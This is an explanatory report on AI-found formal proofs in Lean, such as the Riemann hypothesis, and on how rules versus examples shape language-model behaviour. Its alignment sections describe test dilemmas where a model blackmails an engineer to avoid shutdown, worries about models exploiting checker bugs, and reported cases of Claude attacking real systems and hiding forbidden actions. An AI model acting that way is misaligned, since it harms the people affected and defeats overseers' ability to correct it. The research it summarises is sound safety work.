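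On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code came with a four-page note but no paper. The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Another Anthropic employee, Luke Sernau, released a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November.

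At one line a second, without breaks, the original would take 197 days to read and the shorter version about 21 hours. Nobody has to read either to know that the theorem is true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* estimates that a person instead needs to read about twenty lines, which state the theorems and list the assumptions.

### What people still have to inspect

The statement of the hypothesis is one of those lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

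The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib's version assigns it one, about −0.977. If that value had been zero, the formal statement without the exception would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. According to Artificial Wasteland, Loeffler first announced it without the exception, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The exception turned out to make no difference, but someone had to check that the assigned value wasn't zero to know that.

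A false statement is at least impossible to prove, as long as the kernel works. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required one of Fermat's whole numbers to be more than 0 and less than 1, no number would qualify, and the theorem would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a short proof that did not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

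Theorems can also be weaker than a reader expects without any mistake in the code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

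Even a short statement may depend on long definitions. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The two versions of the Riemann proof use the same text for their statements but different releases of Mathlib, so the names in the text could in principle mean different things. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who checked both, found that the main definitions matched but some of the definitions they depend on didn't, and said that nobody had formally checked that the versions were equivalent.

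A reader also needs to know what the proof assumes. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists adding axioms as one way to cheat, since anyone can prove a theorem in one line by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the original proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the checker itself needs inspecting. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good enough in 2026 to find several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen a model do this unless someone had asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Sutherland ran a checker called nanoda on the full Riemann proof, which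 took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Breitner's checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent, but something has to check that proof too. However many proofs people add, they eventually have to trust a running program, much as Lewis Carroll's pupil needed the ability to draw a conclusion rather than another premise. It helps that this program is small and can check every theorem.

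### Proofs about software

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described similar proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, made with the company Theorem. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input up to a certain size.

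Testing can't give the same guarantee. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need nearly 40 million years to try them all. The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes. They also led Claude to bugs that years of testing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The guarantee may not hold if an application calls a library in some other way or if the real processor differs from the model.

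Not crashing is also a modest requirement. A decompression library could meet it while turning every photograph into a blank page. To rule that out, someone has to specify the correct output. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, follows the published standard for the format.

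Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that verifies software, so they have an interest in saying so, but the examples from mathematics support them. MYCIN's doctors and XCON's engineers had to read the rules that the machine ran. By contrast, someone who uses a checked proof can ignore nearly all of it, but has to read the specification more carefully, because the checker can't verify that the specification describes what people want.

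### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A checker can confirm this from two facts: the pattern holds for the first odd number, and if it holds for the first n, adding the next one, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². That proof leaves no doubt, but many people only see why the pattern holds when they draw a square of dots and add an L-shaped border along two of its sides. A border around a 3-by-3 square needs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dots, the fourth odd number, and makes a 4-by-4 square.

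The Riemann proof came with nothing like the drawing. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the result and looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. Without one, mathematicians can use the theorem but can't easily tell which ideas made the proof work or whether those ideas would solve other problems. MYCIN similarly stored its tetracycline rule without the medical reason for it.

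Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), by a mathematician who distrusts Lean code written by AI, mentions debates over whether people need to decipher such proofs or should just move on. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof gives people less to read, but shortening the code does not explain it.

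## Do stated rules or worked examples guide a language model better?

A proof checker has its rules built in, but a language model has to learn from training how to act on an instruction. People can give it a sentence such as "reply to customers in German" or show it a few hundred replies in German. The sentence is declarative for the people who write and edit it, but the model's ability to act on it is procedural, the same kind of ability that Ryle's chess pupil lacked.

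### Learning from descriptions alone

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model could learn a behaviour just by reading about it. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them, such as that one called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question. To pass, the model had to answer in German without writing a chain of thought first.

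After training on 300 copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, it succeeded 17% of the time. The best model succeeded only 9% of the time when the question named just the company that made the chatbot, which required combining two descriptions. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions reliably, so the main difficulty was acting on them.

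Descriptions had a much larger effect when the model also received rewards. In another experiment, a smaller model earned up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had never read about Pangolin didn't discover the larger reward. One that had read the descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and it tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had led the model to use German but no longer determined when it did so. ACT-R's rule for the storeroom door similarly stopped depending on the fact it came from.

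A companion paper, *Tell, Don't Show* (2023) by Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans, trained models on examples and on general statements that sometimes conflicted with those examples. The statements slightly shifted the models' predictions towards what they implied, and the effect was little stronger in much larger models. Both papers used models that are now old. Later work has had more success with descriptions, partly by giving models more of them and adding reasons.

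### Adding the reasons

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which the company introduced in December 2024, combines telling with showing. It uses written safety policies roughly as follows:

1. Give a model a request and the relevant policy, and have it reason about how the policy applies before it answers.
2. Keep the examples that follow the policy well.
3. Delete the policy from the request, and train the model on the reasoning and the answer.
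4. Continue training with rewards from a second model, which can read the policy and scores answers against it.

The trained model has to recall the policy without seeing it. People can still read and edit the policy as text, but the model learns to apply it from examples. This is a kind of knowledge compilation, so editing the policy doesn't change the model's behavior until someone retrains it.

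In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reasons in such examples matter. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after training on different sets of examples, averaged over three tests.

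| Examples used in training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good reasons for its behaviour | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The researchers got the reasons by telling the model to think carefully about ethics while it wrote the examples. They deleted that instruction before training, as deliberative alignment does with its policy.

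The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, even though they used about 1/28 as much text and looked much less like the tests. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only has to explain what the user should do. The quality of the explanation mattered. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, which states how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

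These results show that examples work better when they include good reasons. All the training sets consisted of examples, so the results are not evidence that rules work better than examples.

Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, so people who relied on the tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

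In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles in Claude's constitution with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, although it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations could help Claude handle exceptions, just as doctors who knew the purpose of MYCIN's tetracycline rule could tell when to break it.

### How far the lessons carry

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on descriptions, in the form of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. When the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers, models learned the facts less well. The researchers think models get most of their knowledge from documents and mostly learn how to use it from conversations.

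A model could memorise the constitution without following it, just as GPT-3 could recall that Pangolin answers in German. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But the models answered questions about their values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

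OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found less benefit from documents. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, one on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and one on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

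The effects depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst.
- In conversations, those two versions did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third.
- When the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three didn't differ significantly.

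On one of the conversation tests, models trained on documents about bad behaviour even behaved better than models trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could then learn good behaviour faster from later training.

The amount of text probably doesn't explain why the two companies got different results. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while 14 million tokens of stories made a clear difference in one of Anthropic's experiments. The content of the documents and the later training also differed. Anthropic found that the benefit survived further training in avoiding harm, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Descriptions may therefore help most when later training gives the model practice in acting on them, as the rewards did in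 the Pangolin experiment. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only the later training.

By December 2026, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, took a more pessimistic view. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey's examples of misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems include attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

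The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because a method can be the best of those tried and still leave serious failures. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons carry over to new situations better than bare examples do, but they warned that their tests covered a limited number of situations.

### Written methods for agents

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they have to guide it with text. Since late 2025, a popular way to do this has been the agent skill, a folder that holds written instructions for a type of task and may also include programs, templates and reference material. The agent's harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, shows the model a short description of each skill and lets it open the full instructions when they look relevant. PLANNER used the pattern at the top of a theorem for a similar purpose, but it matched symbols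 exactly, whereas a language model has to judge whether a description fits.

Like other text in a prompt, skills offer much of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about 2 million skills in public and commercial collections, including some duplicates across sources. In a large sample, the typical instruction file was only about 1,200 tokens.

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help by giving agents 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity, with and without suitable skills. The comparison shows whether the text affects the agents' behaviour, as Smith's second condition requires. Experts wrote each skill for a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to a particular task.

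Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The best combination used GPT-5.5 and rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, so it still failed almost a third of the time with an expert's method available. Agents usually found and opened the right skill, and many of the remaining failures came afterwards. Some agents acknowledged the instructions but did not use them. Success also varied by harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with skills succeeded 60.8% of the time in one and 52.8% in another.

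The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), probably because models already have more practice in the last two. The most useful skills contained details that an agent couldn't work out for itself, such as the quirks of a data source, the exact format of a file or a tested program with sensible settings. Many of these details are facts. For example, a note that a data file uses −999 for a missing measurement is true or false, and an agent could use it in many calculations. The benefit of skills therefore isn't evidence that procedures are better than statements. The study also didn't compare skills with other text of the same length, so some of the gain may come from just giving the agent more information.

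More documentation didn't always help. Short skills raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as those with two or three, though these were different tasks, and the ones with more skills may have been harder to improve.

In three combinations of model and harness, agents that had to write their own skills first had success rates 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but confidently worded. The test measures more than the quality of the instructions, but it shows that a model can write a plausible method that doesn't help.

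Even expert skills made agents slightly worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a skill presented one correct method without indicating when to avoid it. For example, a skill might prescribe an elaborate optimisation for a timetable small enough to arrange by hand. The walking procedure for blocks similarly left its assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues suggest that every skill should include its expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler fallback method. An agent could then check these before deciding whether to follow the procedure.

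These results come from favourable conditions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence about skills comes from tests in which somebody has picked the right skill for each task. In ordinary use, an agent chooses from whatever skills its owner has installed, and it may also have memories of earlier work. The paper proposes a test comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic choice, with and without such memories. Scores can be hard to compare between papers because SkillsBench has changed since its first release. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that 79 of the 87 tasks in the version it used also appear in the version used in an earlier paper, but some of those have different instructions or skills.

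### Keeping the example or the method

An agent can also build a procedural memory from its own work by storing a record of what it did, which is a worked example, or a summary of the general method. For example, a record of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet should help the agent clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer, but only if the agent recognises the two tasks as similar.

Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, compared ways of searching 78 records of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Some searches used the detailed records, which are worked examples. Others used general descriptions, which a language model had written by summarizing the records without the names of the objects, leaving steps such as "find the item" and "heat it". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the worked examples scored slightly higher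 for tasks with familiar objects (0.79 versus 0.75), but the general descriptions scored higher for tasks with unfamiliar ones (0.67 versus 0.57).

This is partly because the search software averaged the numbers for all the words in a record, which loses most of the information about their order. "Take the apple, then heat it" gets a similar average to "heat the apple, then take it". A summary doesn't fix this, but it leaves out the objects' names, so most of its remaining words describe the method.

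The test used only 36 searches, and a language model judged which records were relevant. Its judgements agreed only slightly with people's after correction for chance. Krishnan also tested whether the software could find a useful method, but not whether an agent could carry it out.

### Methods without words

Text takes up space in the prompt, and the model has to process it again at each use. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) replaced the text for each method with a single artificial token, which is represented inside the model as a list of numbers, like an ordinary word, but has no spelling or meaning in English. To teach a method, the researchers showed the model examples of the task and adjusted only the new token's numbers until the token led the model to the right kind of answer. Given a request, the model predicts which of these tokens fits, adds it to the text and then writes its answer.

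The researchers taught models up to 1,000 language tasks in this way and compared the results with a system that retrieved worked examples and put them in the prompt. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, a Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 50.9 with retrieved examples and 67.0 with trained tokens. With all 1,000 tasks in memory, the model chose the right token 97.5% of the time, while the retrieval system found the right task 79.7% of the time.

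The comparison is weaker evidence for tokens than it looks. Another method, which trained a small set of extra weights and kept revisiting old examples, scored 66.5, so most of the advantage came from training of some kind. The retrieval system supplied examples rather than carefully written instructions like those in a skill. The largest model tested had only 8 billion weights, and a stronger one would probably make better use of text.

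Wu and colleagues call retrieved text declarative, because the model has to interpret it at every use, and they compare their tokens to Anderson's compiled skills. Like other compiled knowledge, the tokens are hard to edit because nobody can read them. If a shop changes its refund period from 30 days to 14, someone can find the number 30 in a skill file and replace it. In a trained token, no particular number stands for the 30 days, so someone has to collect new examples, retrain the token, and test whether it learned the change. This is still easier than editing a fact in the model's main weights, because each method has its own token and retraining one leaves the others unchanged.

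Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that at least some of an agent's procedures should be explicit. They favour a goal graph, which records what an agent must achieve before it can pursue each goal. In the game Minecraft, for example, making a diamond axe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron. A person can inspect and correct these links, and a program can use them to reject any action that the model proposes too early. This gives the graph more control over the model's actions than a skill file, which the model may ignore.

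The graph still has to be correct. In the Minecraft work that Leung and colleagues describe, a language model built it from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Language models often put steps in the wrong order, so the model may build its own mistakes into the graph that is supposed to prevent them. Leaving out an ordering can be just as harmful. If a hospital's graph lists "stabilise the patient" and "review insurance coverage" as requirements for surgery but doesn't say which comes first, an agent can follow the graph correctly and review the insurance before stabilising the patient.
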